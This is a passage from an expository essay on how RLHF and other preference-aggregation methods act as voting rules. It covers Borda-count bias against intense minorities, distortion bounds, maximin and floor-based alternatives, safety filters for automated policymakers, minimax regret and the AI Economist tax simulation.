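The scores that reproduce this share put X ahead by ln(0.573/0.427), or about 0.29. The reward model therefore gives the higher score to the output that is worse on average.

Training can turn this narrow lead into a system that produces X almost every time. If the original model produced X and Y equally often, the best policy under the formula above produces X rather than Y at odds of e^(0.29/λ) to 1. With λ = 1, the system produces X 57% of the time, matching the feedback. With λ = 0.1, it produces X 95% of the time.

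The error comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. A person who already picks Y 99.75% of the time can hardly pick it more often, even if their preference gets much stronger. If the minority preferred Y by 60 units instead of 6, X's disadvantage in average utility would grow from 0.6 to 22.2, but its lead in the score would still be 0.29. Near the middle of the curve, comparisons do reflect how strongly people feel. If every gap in the example were a tenth as large, so that the majority preferred X by 0.3 and the minority preferred Y by 0.6, Y would win 51% of comparisons and get the higher score. X gets the higher score once the gaps reach about 1.3 and 2.6 units. So RLHF comes closest to average utility when people are nearly indifferent, and moves toward a headcount as their preferences get stronger.

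### The voting rule inside the score

With more than two outputs, the scores follow a known voting rule, the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count when choices depend on hidden context and developers compare all pairs equally often. Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the chooser's identity or income. Developers who want to stay neutral about values therefore adopt a voting rule without choosing it, as An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

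Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information that could decide whether they can afford college.

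The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are on the list. In the ministry's case, 30% of people prefer option 1 to option 2 and 90% prefer it to option 3, an average of 60%. Option 2 averages 65% and comes first. If someone adds a reworded copy of option 3, option 1 beats the copy by 90 to 10 as well, so its average rises to 70%, while option 2's falls to 63%. Option 1 now comes first, and group C drops to 8, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), part of a growing literature that judges reward models as voting rules, reports that researchers found a way in 2025 to reweight the comparisons so that near-copies no longer have this effect.

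Voters can exploit the same weakness. With the copy on the list, group A could restore option 2 by falsely claiming to prefer option 3 to option 1, which would cut option 1's average to 30%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

The Borda count can agree with average utility, for example when disagreement behaves like random noise with the same spread for every output. A decision that seriously harms one group does not meet this condition, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about a harmless alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if people always choose what they prefer, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. They do not regard giving less weight to extreme preferences as purely a defect. It hurts the students who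 need the grant, but a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

Developers can at least detect hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. In their dataset, some people had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, without labels showing which was which. Differences between outputs explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% when the model was trained on only the helpfulness choices and 77% on only the harmlessness choices. The range also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from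 68% to 66%. This cautious scoring favours outputs that nobody strongly dislikes, much as maximin would, but it still relies only on comparisons.

### Unanimous preferences that the score reverses

Real reward models compute scores from features of an output so that they can score outputs nobody has compared. This means they cannot set each output's score separately. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined the case in which a score is a weighted sum of features, and tested two conditions. Under Arrow's Pareto condition, if everyone prefers one output to another, it must rank higher. Under pairwise majority consistency, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the model can produce that ranking, it must do so. They proved that the usual way of fitting Bradley–Terry scores can violate both conditions, as can a broad class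 of similar methods.

A model that scores options by fitting people's choices can overrule a preference that everyone shares. Suppose benefit schemes differ in how strictly they check claimants and how fast they pay. Everyone wants faster payment, but they care much more about checks, which 60% want stricter and 40% want looser. In half of the comparisons, one scheme is one step stricter and the speeds are equal. In the other half, one scheme is two steps stricter and also pays a week sooner. The stricter scheme wins 60% of the time in both, so both gaps in score should be ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. One step of strictness is then worth 0.41 and two steps are worth 0.81, so paying a week sooner must be worth −0.41, which means the model penalises fast payment. Even if 1% of the comparisons are between schemes that differ only in speed, and everyone picks the faster one, the best-fitting weight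 on speed is still about −0.18.

Ge and colleagues designed a replacement that meets both conditions. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard model on synthetic and real data, but it is not yet known how to run it efficiently with many outputs. Neither method protects a minority with intense preferences. In the 60/40 example, majority consistency requires X to rank first, so even a system that fully satisfied it would choose the output that is worse on average.

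### How far the average can fall

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. They look for the highest distortion possible with unlimited comparisons. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β multiplies each gap in utility before it enters the logistic curve, so a higher β means that people choose more consistently. The 60/40 example corresponds to β = 6. X gives the majority 0.5 and the minority 0, while Y gives the majority 0 and the minority 1, so the average utility is 0.30 for X and 0.40 for Y. A policy that always picks X has a distortion of 0.40/0.30, or about 1.33.

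Much worse cases exist. The table gives approximate worst-case distortion when β is large.

| Method | Free to choose any policy | Must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback, the alternative in the table, looks for a policy (possibly a random mixture of outputs) that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a score. It therefore picks option 2 in the ministry's case with or without the copied option. But it picks X in the 60/40 example, since X wins 57% of comparisons.

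The exact limit in the last two rows is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 3.01 at β = 6. To prove that no method can do better, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. With β = 6, for example, about 3% of people could get a utility of 1 from output a and 0 from every other output, while the remaining 97% get 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. The many weak preferences exactly balance the few strong ones, so every output wins half its comparisons with every other. Output a gives three times as much utility on average as any alternative, but a developer could not tell this from the comparisons.

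RLHF's exponential losses can also fall on the majority. Suppose people mostly compare outputs a and b with a popular output c, which the original model almost never produces. With β = 6, let 1% of people get a utility of 1 from b and 0 from a and c. The others get 1 from c, 1/6 from a and 0 from b. The majority rarely picks a or b over c, so the 1% are enough to make b beat c more often than a does. Training has to keep the model near the original, so it cannot move to c. It moves to b, which has an average utility of 0.01, instead of a, which has 0.165. The scores fit the common comparisons with c better than the rare comparison between a and b, even though the model can only move to a or b.

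Collecting several choices from each person could help, because one person's pattern of answers contains information that pooled data lose. With enough repeated comparisons from a single person, the Bradley–Terry model recovers all the gaps between their utilities, but it does so by treating consistency as strength of feeling. A person who picks Y every time may have a great deal at stake or may be sure of a small preference. Treating these cases alike assumes that everyone has the same β, the parameter that sets how closely choices follow utilities. This is an assumption about how to compare utilities between people, and the choices alone cannot confirm it.

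### A correction that needs symmetry

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, attribute the bias to how RLHF weights people's preferences. When the differences between outputs follow a normal distribution, RLHF recovers a weighted average of those preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who picks one of two outputs 95% of the time has a variance of 0.048 on that pair, while someone who picks it 99.75% of the time has a variance of 0.0025. People who choose more consistently therefore get less weight. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people prefer an option by one unit and 30% oppose it by M units. RLHF selects the option no matter how large M is.

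Aouad and colleagues' correction, the sign estimator, trains the program to predict only which output wins each comparison, whereas standard training fits the percentage of people who choose each output. The sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes an output more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences (zero is perfect) fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the estimate disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%.

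The symmetry assumption is most likely to fail when a policy imposes large losses on a few people and small gains on many. The 60/40 example is asymmetric, and the sign estimator picks X because X wins the majority of comparisons. The estimator helps RLHF estimate the average preference more accurately when a population's disagreements are balanced, but it does little for a minority with strong preferences.

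### Finding the people who lose

A distortion ratio measures the loss to the population as a whole. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure gains and losses for each person. They fit a separate set of preferences for each participant, expressed as weights on the features of the outputs. They then summarise a system's behaviour as its impact, a list of numbers that records how far its choices move each feature compared with choosing at random. Multiplying each of a person's weights by the impact on that feature and adding the results gives that person's gain or loss relative to random choice. In the 60/40 example, a system that produces X 57% of the time gives each member of the majority a gain of 0.22 and each member of the minority a loss of 0.44, so people do slightly worse on average than they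 would under random choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, if the questions in training resemble those in use, a system that keeps the probabilities implied by its scores has the same impact as one that answers each question by following a randomly chosen labeller. Random choice gives minorities some influence, and nobody gains by lying to such a system. Group A's trick with option 3 works only when the system always picks the top-scoring option. Stronger optimisation removes the minority's influence. At λ = 0.1, each minority member in the 60/40 example loses 2.7 instead of 0.44. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, even without stronger optimisation, following a random labeller can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a few people care intensely and almost everyone else mildly disagrees.

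The method was applied to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and chatbot responses. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. RLHF left some of them worse off than random choice would have, and so did the policy that maximises total welfare. A harm limit, which forbids any policy that pushes a person below a set level, removed these losses. Average welfare fell as the limit tightened, mostly because of a few people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. The extreme case from the theory did not arise in any of the four datasets.

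The list of losers can be no more accurate than the fitted preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer intensity from consistency, which has the difficulty already described, and people who never gave feedback do not appear at all. Asking people directly how much they care would invite exaggeration, so the voting procedures that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove safe from manipulation use only which side of each question a person is on. A designer who wants honest answers may therefore have to give up information about how strongly people care, which is what an intense minority most needs to convey.

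### Separate scores for separate groups

Another approach is to stop pooling the feedback. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that no single reward model can represent a population with diverse preferences. They fit a separate reward model for each group, then apply the maximin rule to groups by training a single policy to maximise the average score of whichever group does worst, minus the usual penalty for distance from the original model.

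Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, let the designer choose among the utilitarian rule, Nash welfare and maximin. In their example, half the population gives outputs A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so standard RLHF may settle on A or C, which gives one half a reward of 0. When each group's rewards are modelled separately, B ranks highest under both Nash welfare and maximin. All three outputs still rank equally under the utilitarian rule because they have the same average. The method learns the groups' rewards jointly, so a group with little data can benefit from what it has in common with others. It then evaluates each policy using a pessimistic estimate of those rewards, to avoid choosing one that looks good only because data about it are scarce. Zhong, Gao and colleagues prove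 limits on how far the result can fall short of the best policy under the chosen rule.

The table shows how much the choice of rule matters in the 60/40 example. It sets each group's utility from its less preferred output at zero.

| Rule | Chance of producing X | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled score | 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 0 | 6.0 | 2.40 |
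| Nash welfare, counting each person | 60% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.04 |
| Maximin | 67% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

Maximin does not depend on group size, so it would choose the same mixture if the minority were 1% of the population. This protects small groups, but it can also let a group that is hard to please control the outcome for everyone else. Suppose the minority is 1% and gets only 0.5 from Y. Maximin then produces X 14% of the time, which gives both groups a utility of 0.43, while the other 99% could have had 3 if X were always produced.

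The designer also chooses where to set zero on each group's scale in the table. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores, so adding 10 to all of the minority's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Maximin would then always select X, because the minority would count as well off. A designer who uses maximin must therefore justify a common baseline for all groups, such as the result of random choice, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use.

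Someone must also define the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues infer them from patterns in the choices, while Zhong and colleagues assume that the data record each person's group and that the groups' weights are given. A poor choice of groups can remove the protection completely. If developers group people by region, and each region contains the same 60/40 mix, every region's score favours X and maximin chooses X.

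In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) allow groups to overlap, so one person can count as young, rural and disabled at once. Their system can give people different outputs depending on their groups, and it guarantees every listed group the best distortion limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. To reach the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up 10%, developers need about ten times as many comparisons overall.

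When each person can have their own coffee or chatbot response, giving people different outputs removes much of the conflict. A ministry that must set one tax schedule or one school timetable can't do this, so it still needs a rule for deciding who loses.

### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Developers also decide whose preferences to record accurately in the first place. To save money, some ask an AI model to predict how people would choose and collect human answers for only part of the data. The predictions are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat the human answers as a scarce resource and use a welfare function to distribute them. Each person's utility, U, is a measure of how accurately the training data represent their preferences. The value of collecting one more answer from a person is roughly

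(expected reduction in error) × (priority weight) × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The last factor works like the weights in the power mean, with ρ in place of q. Ding and colleagues set ρ to −5 to favour poorly represented people. At that setting, an equal reduction in error is worth about four times as much for someone with a U of 0.6 as for someone with a U of 0.9. Ding and colleagues also double the priority weight for a designated group, which in their experiments is a random 10% of the population.

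Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with synthetic preferences. Systems trained only on AI predictions had lower predictive accuracy than systems trained only on true answers. Using human-style answers for 20% of comparisons and AI predictions for the rest closed 75–86% of that gap. The researchers also proved that maximising average accuracy can leave one group with almost none, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum.

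Accurate records help a minority only if the next stage uses them. Ding and colleagues distribute utility in the form of accurate representation, but a person whose preferences are represented perfectly can still lose. In the 60/40 example, recording everyone's true preference without error would raise X's share of the wins from 57% to 60%.

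## Floors, rights and uncertainty about the objective

Most of the rules described so far combine every gain and loss into one score, so a large enough gain for some people can usually outweigh a severe loss to others. Designers who find this unacceptable have two main alternatives. They can treat the worst losses as constraints instead of counting them in the score, or they can avoid committing the system to a single score.

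### Floors and lexical order

A floor is a minimum that no group may fall below, however much other groups would gain. Designers can enforce one through lexical order, in which the program first discards every option that puts a group below the floor and then picks the best of the rest under an ordinary welfare function. In the ministry's case, option 1 leaves group C at 8, so a floor of 15 removes it, and the utilitarian rule then picks option 2. Option 2 leaves C at 20, so a floor of 25 removes it as well, and only option 3 remains.

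Unlike maximin, a floor has no further effect once everyone is above it. A floor of 25 allows the hypothetical fourth option (100 each for groups A and B, 33 for C), which maximin ruled out because it gave C one point less than another option did.

A large penalty can give the same answer as a floor, but large enough gains to other people can still outweigh it. Suppose the ministry subtracts M from the total for every point that each person falls below 25. Option 2 leaves ten people five points short, a shortfall of 50, and its total before the penalty is 700 higher than option 3's, so option 3 wins once M exceeds 14. But at M = 20, option 2 would win if group A's score under it rose from 64 to 70, even with C still at 20. Under lexical order, no gain to group A could have this effect. If at least one option on a fixed list meets the floor, some penalty is always large enough to give the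 same answer as lexical order, but that penalty may fail when the list changes.

The main objection to a strict floor is that it lets a tiny shortfall outweigh any benefit to others. With a floor of 25, the ministry would have to reject an option that gave C 24.9 and everyone else 100. Almost any policy also has some chance of pushing somebody below the floor, so a floor that tolerates no risk would forbid almost everything. Designers can allow a small probability of a breach, but they must then weigh the risk to a few people against the benefits to everyone else, which is the kind of trade-off the floor was meant to prevent.

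Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes adding up gains and losses only above agreed floors. Evaluators would first profile how a policy or an AI system changes each affected group's health, security, relationships and control over their lives, compared with what would have happened otherwise. They could then calculate a summary score to compare alternatives, but a good score could not justify pushing anyone below a floor. Ruan describes four kinds of floor. Basic floors cover health and material security, agency floors include consent and the right to appeal to a human, distributional floors stop small gains to many from hiding severe harm to a minority, and planetary floors protect the environment.

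The proposal is conceptual and has no equations, so its effect depends on how designers implement it. Ruan lists hard floors, lexical priority, vetoes and steep penalties as possible methods, but a steep penalty still lets a group fall below the minimum if the gain is large enough. The wording of a floor matters too. Group C already scores 30, so if the floor is 35, a ban on pushing people below it does not protect C. Ruan holds that no formula can supply the floors and that they need democratic and professional justification.

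### When no option meets every floor

None of the ministry's three options meets a floor of 35. An optimiser with strict constraints would return no solution, so the ministry needs a fallback rule.

| What the fallback rule minimises | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people below 35 | 10 | 40 | 10 | Options 1 and 3 tie |
| Total shortfall | 270 | 300 | 10 | Option 3 |
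| Largest shortfall for one person | 27 | 15 | 1 | Option 3 |

If the ministry counts the people below the floor and breaks the tie by total utility, it chooses option 1 and group C falls to 8. A headcount treats missing the floor by 27 points as no worse than missing it by one. The ministry could rank the floors, for example by protecting health before income, but then the group whose floor comes last carries the risk. Ambitious floors without a careful fallback may therefore protect people less well than modest floors.

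A floor limits how badly off people may end up, whereas a right can forbid a way of treating someone, such as stopping their benefits without a hearing, even when the outcome would be good. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that respecting rights differs from minimising the number of violations. A system that minimised violations would deny one claimant a hearing if this freed staff to hear two others, but a system whose own actions were constrained by the right could not, even if more people went unheard as a result. Critics find such a constraint hard to justify, because anyone who thinks unfair treatment is bad has a reason to want less of it.

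### A proof of safety for an automated government

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) examines what designers would have to know to guarantee in advance that an automated policymaker serves the public. The policymaker makes repeated decisions, such as setting tax rates, in a society that changes in response.

They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the probability of moving to each new state, which depends only on the current state and the action. A social Markov decision process adds a utility for each person in each state. The program's reward for reaching a state is W, a power mean of everyone's utilities there. Its objective is the expected value of

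W(next state) + γ·W(the state after) + γ²·W(the one after that) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later welfare count for less. At γ = 0.95, welfare ten steps later counts for about 60% as much. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the population and its preferences stay the same.

They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, from any starting state, its expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method for building one relies on a world model, a program that predicts the effects of each action. The policymaker simulates possible next states, uses a random sample of people's ratings of those states, looks several steps ahead in the same way, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a policy of this kind exists if, for every state and action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence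 between the true probabilities and the model's satisfies

divergence < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

Here ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest possible discounted welfare. If utilities span one unit and γ is 0.95, ΔW is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Setting ε = 1 allows the policy to fall short of the best by 5% of that range. The bound is then 0.05⁴/(8 × 400), or about 2 in a billion. For an event whose true probability is 50%, the model's estimate would have to be within about 0.003 percentage points, which is far more accurate than any existing model of an economy.

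The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still work, though without the guarantee. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to be a primary tool for social decisions. They also point out that nobody can measure a model's accuracy exactly without knowing the true probabilities.

The theorems exclude maximin because a sample can miss the worst-off person. A sample of 1,000 people from a population of a million has a 99.9% chance of missing any particular person.

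### What "safe" guarantees

Because the first guarantee is so demanding, Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a weaker one. A policy is safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leaves society in a position from which some future policy could achieve an expected discounted welfare of at least ω, a threshold the designer chooses. This definition is meant to prevent destructive decisions, including those that please people immediately but ruin their prospects.

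Designers can add this protection to any existing system, even one whose workings they don't understand, by filtering its actions. An action's value is the welfare of the next step plus γ times the best welfare achievable afterwards. The next step's welfare cannot exceed the maximum utility U_max, so an action with a value of at least γω + U_max leaves welfare of at least ω achievable afterwards. The filter adds a margin to this threshold for errors in the model and the sampling, and blocks every action whose estimated value is below the total.

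If the model is poor, the margin becomes so large that no action passes and the system stops acting. With utilities from 0 to 1, γ = 0.95 and ω = 10 (half the maximum), this happens once the model's estimate of a 50% probability could be off by more than about 1.2 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that when the filter blocks every action, society is probably not in a destructive state at that moment. But a government that stops acting still affects people waiting for a benefit or flood protection.

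A policy that is safe in this sense can ruin a small group. Suppose an action permanently reduces 1% of people to a utility of 0.01 and leaves everyone else at 0.8. Average utility is 0.79, which gives a discounted welfare of about 15.8, above the required 10. Nash welfare gives 15.3, so it also permits the action. A power mean with q = −1 gives 8.9 and would block it. But if the ruined group were 0.1% of the population, the same rule would give 14.8 and permit it. The definition also requires only that a good future remain possible, not that the system bring it about.

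Designers could instead set a separate ω for each group. They would have to name the groups in advance and sample enough people from each. They would also have to check that a single future policy could meet every group's minimum, because one policy might meet group B's minimum and another group C's, while no policy meets both.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Floors and welfare functions both require designers to settle on principles. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions should instead have uncertain objectives. He drew on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. These theorems prove that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain sets of principles, even though each principle seems hard to reject.

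Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three populations, on a scale where a utility of zero marks a life neither good nor bad. Population P has 100 people at 80. Population Q has the same people at 81, plus another 100 at 5. Population R has 200 people at 44. Q seems better than P, since the original people all gain and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems better than Q, since it has more total wellbeing and no inequality. But many people think P is better than R, because the people in P have much better lives. These three judgements form a cycle, so any complete ranking must contradict at least one of them.

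Eckersley considers two ways to represent uncertainty. In the first, the system uses a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. If the system is certain that R is better than Q and that Q is better than P, it must conclude that R is better than P, which contradicts the third judgement. To avoid contradicting any of the three, it has to leave at least two uncertain. In the second, the system assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the n judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken, which is one in three when there are three judgements.

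*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Eckersley among the critics of treating human preferences as a utility function for a system to optimise, which is a common approach in AI research. His theorems show that no formula can resolve certain conflicts between principles. They are less decisive for the ministry, whose options affect a fixed population. Any of the power means ranks those options without contradiction, but people disagree about which one to use. The ministry can still reasonably represent that disagreement as uncertainty, but it then needs a method for acting under that uncertainty.

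### Minimax regret

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) compares methods for decision-makers who cannot credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose the average result of treatment A is somewhere between 40 and 60, and that of treatment B between 30 and 80. A decision-maker using maximin chooses A because its worst possible result is better. Minimax regret instead minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the gap between a choice's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. A could turn out up to 40 points worse than B, while B could turn out at most 30 points worse than A, so a decision-maker using minimax regret chooses B. If different patients can have different treatments, that decision-maker gives B to 57% of them and A to the rest.

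*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) applies maximin and minimax regret to the choice facing a planner who knows how well off people are now and how they would vote on a proposal, but not how much they would gain or lose. Maximin always keeps the status quo. Minimax regret adopts the proposal if the share of people in favour exceeds average current utility, measured from 0 to 1. The ministry's average is 0.45 and 90% of people prefer option 1 to the present programme, so minimax regret would adopt option 1. This would leave group C at 8, because the rule addresses uncertainty about average utility and does not protect minorities.

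The ministry can allow for uncertainty about the objective by calculating each option's regret under several welfare functions. An option's regret is the gap between its score and the best score under the same function. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a similar method for a system that has only a range of possible utility functions for its user. The table shows the regret of each of the ministry's options, using the scores from the power means.

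| Welfare function | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Nash | 3.7 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Maximin | 26.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 26.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 |

Option 3 has the smallest maximum regret. The method is attractive because officials who disagree about ethics can each add their preferred function to the list, then together choose an option that none of them considers a disaster. But the result depends on how the ministry compares regret under one function with regret under another. If it rescales each row so that the worst option has a regret of 1, the largest regrets become 1, 0.54 and 1, and option 2 becomes the choice. The ministry has no neutral way to decide whether losing seven points of average utility is worse than losing seven points for the worst-off group.

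The list of functions matters just as much. If the ministry replaces maximin with the power mean at q = −1, the options' largest regrets are 9.5, 1.1 and 7.0, and option 2 is chosen again. The Nash row does not affect the result in the table. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes this as typical, since a few extreme scenarios usually determine the outcome.

According to the same work, people who propose options can manipulate minimax regret, because adding an option can change the choice between two others. Suppose group A proposes an option that gives A 90, B 30 and C 1. Its average of 63.1 raises option 3's regret under the utilitarian rule to 20.7. Option 2's largest regret is still 14, so option 2 now wins instead of option 3. The new option loses because its regret under maximin is 33, but group A gets 64 instead of 44.

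When decisions can vary continuously, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* shows that the only way to rule out such effects is to combine regrets using probabilities, which is equivalent to minimising expected cost. For the ministry, this would mean weighting each welfare function and adding up the results, which returns to the single sum.

### Values that may not fit one scale

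Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions have no correct number to find. He relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Uncertainty about welfare functions, by contrast, suggests that a correct one exists and the designers haven't identified it.

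Chang argues that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a diner tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, adding cream that slightly improves the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the diner may still find neither tastier, in which case the original desserts were not equal. An objective function cannot represent this relation, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

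Chang rules out ignorance as an explanation because the diner has tasted both desserts and is the authority on how they taste. This step is less convincing for public policy, because nobody has that kind of authority over whether option 2 is better for society than option 3. Officials who cannot rank the two may not know the answer. The philosopher John Broome has defended another possibility, that "better than" has vague boundaries, as "bald" does.

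Goodman applies the idea to definitions of fairness, of which researchers have proposed more than twenty. Suppose 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants would do a job well, and an employer has no other information about them. Scores that match these chances, as one definition requires, are 0.5 for every man and 0.2 for every woman. But women who would do the job well then score lower than men who would, which violates another common definition. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such definitions generally conflict. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par, but the theorem shows only that an employer cannot satisfy them all. One definition could still be better than another for a particular purpose.

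Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a reason for choosing it. Goodman argues that only people can make such commitments and that they should not delegate them to AI. His argument is compatible with using objective functions, since people can commit to a definition of fairness and then build a system that follows it. But it counts against expecting a system to discover the right definition by observing people's past choices.

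### What a choice reveals

A system that has to act makes a trade-off even if its designers never wrote one down. If it selects option 3 over option 2, anyone who gives groups A and B equal weight can infer that a point for a member of C counts at least six times as much as a point for anyone else. The same inference applies to systems that use lexical floors or minimax regret. People affected by a system can use this inference to challenge a decision, even if the operator insists that the values involved can't be measured.

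In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a general version of this idea, that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some function. Manski cautions that such a function is a mathematical construct and may not express what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. A single choice also reveals only a range of weights. If the ministry chose option 3 because option 2 would have broken a floor, a weight of six on group C would be a poor guide to its next choice, when every option might be above the floor.

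A system without a complete ranking can also make a series of choices that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose it may switch between options it treats as on a par, and it treats option 2 as on a par with both option 3 and a version of option 3 that gives everyone one extra point. It starts with the improved version of option 3, switches to option 2, and then switches to the ordinary option 3. Each switch is permissible, but everyone has lost a point. The system can avoid this by recording its earlier choices and refusing any switch to an option worse than one it gave up.

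Referring unranked choices to people avoids giving the system a trade-off that nobody has approved, but somebody still has to make one. Eckersley conceded that a system whose principles conflict has no ideal way to proceed, and that it would violate some of them "at least by inaction". The ministry's current programme is ending, so if the system refers the choice to officials and they cannot agree in time, all three groups will be left without one.

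## Simulated economies and simulated reallocation

Officials who cannot agree on an objective can still find out what each candidate objective would do. They can give each one to a planner in a simulated economy, or apply it to the records of people who have already used a service, and see who would gain and who would lose before it affects anyone. The results also depend on what the designers assume about how people behave and what makes them better off.

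### Workers and a planner who both learn

The best-known simulation of this kind is the AI Economist, a program that sets income tax. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, put four simulated workers on a grid, and ten in a larger version. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action costs effort, and building costs ten times as much as gathering. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a preprint with the same title, define a worker's utility as

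u = (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L

Here C is the number of coins the worker has after tax and L is the total effort spent. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra coin adds less utility than the last. A worker with twice as many coins as another gains about 15% less utility from one more coin.

The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is split equally among the workers. It observes incomes and trades but not skill. The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error, the workers to raise their own utility and the planner to raise its objective. Training them together is unstable because new taxes change which work pays, and the workers' response changes which taxes are best. The workers therefore train first without taxes and then under nearly random rates before the planner starts to optimise.

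The workers learned some familiar behaviour that nobody had programmed. Those with little building skill gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled, who built. High earners lowered their tax bills by alternating between years of high and low income.

### The exchange rate inside a product

Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives. One multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by equality:

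equality = 1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini

N is the number of workers. If one of four workers owns everything, the Gini coefficient is 0.75, and the factor of 4/3 makes equality zero.

Multiplying equality by productivity sets an exchange rate between them, even though neither has a visible weight. A 10% fall in productivity is acceptable whenever equality rises by more than about 11%. Economics doesn't require that rate, and a designer could choose a different one by squaring productivity before multiplying. In the ministry's case, with average utility in place of productivity, the choice between these two rates determines the outcome.

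| | Average | Equality | Average × equality | Average² × equality |
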